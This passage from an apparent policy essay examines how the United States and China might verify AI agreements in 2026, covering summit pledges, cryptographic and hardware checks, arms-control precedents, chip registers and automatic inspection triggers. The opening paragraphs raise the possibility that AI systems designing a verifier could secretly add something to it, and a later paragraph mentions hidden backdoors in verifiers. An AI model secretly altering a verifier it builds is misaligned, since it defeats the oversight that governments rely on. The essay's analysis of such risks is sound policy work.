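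Before relying on a verifier designed by AIs, the two governments would have to check that its chips ran only the agreed model, that the model would enforce the agreed terms, and that the AIs hadn't added anything else to it. Tamper-evident chips help only with the first. For the other two, people would have to examine a design they couldn't fully understand, with help from the AI systems they were checking.

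The same team has since published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. According to Rodriguez and Cox, superintelligence then arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work, and the countries keep the process reversible. In this scenario, the governments set up the checks before either has an AI too capable for people to test.

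## The United States, China and verification in 2026

Any serious limit on AI would have to apply to the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. In 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They set up talks on AI and a way to report incidents, but neither country has committed to letting the other verify anything.

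### What the two governments agreed

The May meeting covered limits on AI, but the two sides signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On September 20, a few days before Xi came to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He described this as a line of communication, not a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, although that was the topic Beijing most wanted to discuss.

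After the visit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Both governments promised another exchange of views by the end of November, but neither appears to have said publicly whether it took place.

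At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, the presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China had also used that phrase in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. Trump was still rejecting global AI regulation that week, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

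The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

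It resembles the understanding Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding didn't include any way to check compliance either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats it as the only concrete one the two countries had reached on AI by July 2026.

### From a phrase to a claim someone can check

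Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors. They argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks, because each would have better grounds to believe that the other was keeping its commitments. They draw lessons from past cooperation and examine how to turn a goal for AI governance into a concrete, checkable claim.

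Inspectors couldn't test a goal like "always under human control" as it stands, because it doesn't specify which systems it covers or what the humans have to do. A narrower rule might require an officer to approve every strike that an AI system recommends. An army could keep a signed record of each approval, and inspectors could look for strikes without one. But an officer who approved 500 recommendations in an hour would spend about seven seconds on each, which is hard to call control even though the records would show that a person approved every strike.

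Armies are also unlikely to let a rival read their targeting records, and Harack and colleagues expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons. The one subject on which the presidents reportedly reached a specific understanding is therefore among the hardest to verify.

Rules for civilian models are easier to turn into checks. Suppose the United States and China promised not to release any model that fails an agreed test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. An inspector could check that a model was tested, that the reported score is correct, and that the data center is now running the same model.

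Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In this example, oversight would probably mean watching the test or reviewing its records. A proof would be cryptographic evidence that the model gave the recorded answers. Infrastructure would include the chips, network taps and sensors that show what the data center is running.

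An inspector agent would depend on all three. It does an overseer's job when it reads and judges records, but both sides would also need to trust the hardware it runs on and have evidence that the agreed model produced the verdict. A weakness in any of these could make the verdict worthless, so even with an AI verifier, the two countries would still have to do the slower work on chips and cryptography.

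Technical proof of compliance has supporters in both the United States and China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, makes almost the same case for a treaty between the two countries.

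Both articles overstate how mature the method is. Such proofs are still slow even for fairly small models, and a proof that a test ran correctly doesn't show that it was a good test. Shih and colleagues are more cautious. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and companies.

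They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust, since either might suspect a hidden backdoor in a verifier the other had built alone. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already asked which kinds of safety research rivals could share without advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing secrets or giving a partner a chance to do harm. They thought verification research might be one suitable area.

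### Who inspected whom in earlier treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. It includes 99 verification mechanisms from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. At an event in April 2026, researchers used it to look for lessons for AI. The percentages in the table come from *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues.

| Who does the checking | Agreements between two states | Agreements among more states |
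|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| A body the treaty created, or an existing organization | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, gives an example of states inspecting each other. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

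If the United States and China followed this pattern, each would run its own AI verifier on the other's records, with no neutral body involved. Cankaya's guarded facility fits the pattern fairly well, since each side brings its own computer. But its two-of-three voting rule also needs a third party's computer, which has much less precedent. Only 3 of the 61 mechanisms between two states involved an institution of any kind.

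Other findings favor verification by an institution. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. An AI verifier that watches telemetry or samples a data center's traffic every day is a form of remote monitoring. If two rivals ran one without an institution, they would be combining remote monitoring with mutual inspection, which has seldom been done.

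Institutions also run 9 of the 13 mechanisms that provide for challenge inspections, though they run only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. About 43% of institutional mechanisms therefore provide for such inspections, compared with 5% of those in which states inspect each other.

These figures describe what states agreed to, not which arrangements worked best. Many of the 99 mechanisms may also come from a few detailed treaties. Institutions may do more remote monitoring because the IAEA oversees civilian nuclear plants, where cameras reveal less than they would at a missile base. A civilian data center might be closer to a nuclear plant in this respect, although its model weights could be as sensitive as anything at a missile base.

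Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and meanwhile prepare for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges won't be enough and want a new, purpose-built organization, though they admit it would struggle to hire. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI verifiers could reduce the number of inspectors the organization needed, but the people who tested those verifiers for weaknesses would have to come from the same pool of highly paid engineers.

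Under the nuclear test ban treaty, the CTBTO collects data for all member states but leaves each to draw its own conclusions. The United States and China could reach a similar compromise by agreeing on the sensors, hashes and samples, then letting each government analyze the data with its own model. They would still need a guarded room for anything secret.

### Reasons to refuse

Chips are the largest source of mistrust. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit. China would therefore be discussing chip inspections with a government that is trying to restrict its supply of those chips.

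A register of chips would make this more awkward. An accurate Chinese register would have to include the H100s smuggled into the country, and it could show American officials which companies had them and perhaps how they got there. China might refuse to provide such a register unless the treaty protected the chips' owners from punishment, and Washington would probably see that protection as a reward for smuggling.

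Methods developed to enforce the export controls could also help verify compliance with a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers ways to confirm that chips are still in an authorized place, that their users are legitimate, and that nobody is using them for a prohibited purpose. It concentrates on methods that could be in place within about a year. But China may be reluctant to accept tracking that began as a way to deny it chips, and checks on American exports don't cover the chips Huawei makes.

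In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Because distillation doesn't require stolen weights, an inspection system that leaked enough of an American model's replies could help a Chinese company train a rival model. Strict limits on what leaves the guarded room would therefore matter even if the weights were secure.

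Some American critics doubt that China would negotiate honestly. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, they argue that Beijing has a long record of dissembling in arms control and would use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. Dong is wary of safety standards set by American institutions. That wariness would probably extend to an inspector agent trained by an American company or tested by an American agency.

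A treaty could also fail because it leaves one side ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Better verification wouldn't resolve this. Even if a perfect AI verifier showed that both sides were complying, a side that considered the rule unfair would have more reason to look for a way around it.

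### Reasons to agree anyway

The mistrust is also why verification would be useful. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses this answer to argue that a deal depends on each side being able to confirm what the other is doing.

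In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They thought their companies were close to fully automating AI research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

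Chinese experts often stress dangers that neither government would intend. In June, Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, published essays warning that one country could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation by the other, and that AI could give small groups access to biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. A later essay from the center notes that leaders of AI laboratories in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence.

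Former American officials give a more self-interested reason to talk. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they told the *South China Morning Post* a dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade skeptics in Washington, but giving away such insight is roughly what a Chinese security official would fear. An AI verifier that released only an agreed answer should reduce that fear, though it would also give Washington less insight.

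### Whether "human control" allows an automatic response

If both countries insist that AI stay under human control, it isn't obvious what an AI verifier's alarm should be allowed to trigger automatically. One could argue that people exercise control when they decide in advance what the alarm triggers, just as they do when they connect a fire alarm to the fire station. One could also argue that a program shouldn't be able to start a confrontation between nuclear powers unless a person has looked at the evidence. The understanding Bessent described seems to settle only the extreme case. A person would have to be involved in a strike on a suspected data center, because that would be a military decision, but a request for more records wouldn't be a military decision.

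Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor automatic triggers. They point out that states historically haven't demanded challenge inspections when the suspected state has a powerful ally, and conclude that inspections shouldn't depend on a state's willingness to accuse another. The same problem could arise between the United States and China. China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and a government about to sign a trade deal might not mention an alarm. Automatic triggers would also be faster, since a large data center could exceed MIRI's training ceiling before diplomats had arranged a meeting.

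*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that human oversight remains critical until states accept formal definitions of the capabilities they want to prohibit. A program can count FLOP without such definitions, but it can't consistently decide whether a project is forbidden weapons research if the two governments define that differently.

False alarms are the more practical objection. Kimpson and colleagues' power-meter detector raised three in 2,000 simulated days. If it performed as well at 100 real data centers, it would produce about 55 false alarms a year. Inspecting a site after each one would require about three times the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed. Automatically shutting down the chips would be worse, because it would interrupt lawful businesses about once a week and give attackers a reason to trigger alarms on purpose.

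Different consequences could follow different rules. An alarm could automatically preserve the relevant records and start a second test, since neither does much harm if the alarm is false. Penalties could always require a human decision. Inspections are harder to assign a rule, because leaving them to the two governments might give each a veto, as in MIRI's draft. As a compromise, an inspection could go ahead unless both governments agreed to cancel it. People would remain in control, but the suspected country couldn't block the inspection alone. The treaty would also need an annual limit on these inspections, or one side could refuse every cancellation just to get its inspectors into the other's data centers.

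Any of these rules would only get inspectors to a site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their survey of proposals doesn't specify how states should respond to a proven violation, or how the United States and China would each check that the other was properly enforcing the rules at home.

### What they could try first

Few specialists expect the two countries to begin with a treaty. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow projects, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and joint or parallel exercises. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", a modest alternative to a joint deal. This approach would avoid most disputes about inspections, but it would leave open Vance's question of whether China would pause too.

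The new incident channel could give both governments some practice with small versions of the problems that a treaty would raise. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes technical subgroups and a joint review after each incident. If an AI agent from one country broke into a system in the other, the first country's government would want to show that nobody had ordered the attack. It would have to decide which logs to share, and the other government would have to decide whether to believe them.

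Such work needs engineers to take part in the talks. When the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Drawing on the history of nuclear verification, Panda (2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts in *Trust, but P(verify)*, and argues that they should do the technical work now even if a political opening seems unlikely. IFP wants the official dialogue itself to prepare verification measures.

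Another common suggestion is to share methods of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority*, MacCarthy thinks the two countries could exchange the best ways to test whether models help people make biological or chemical weapons, and cites earlier cooperation on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques for arms control. To red-team AI verifiers, the two sides could hold a joint contest in which each tried to hide a training run from the other's detector.

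They could hold it at a civilian data center in each country, using an open-weight model and public data so that little would be secret. A Chinese site with Huawei chips would be especially useful, because Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier only on Nvidia chips. Several months of ordinary work would also give both sides a measured false-alarm rate, which most of the proposals still lack.

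A trial's results would probably look better than a treaty's, because each government would have a reason to hold back its best concealment methods so the other side couldn't learn to detect them. A trial at a civilian site would also reveal little about how an army would react to inspectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes computing limits specifically for military AI, because limits on general-purpose models could harm innovation, privacy and competitiveness. That would leave most companies alone, but inspectors would have to begin at the sites where both governments have the most to hide.
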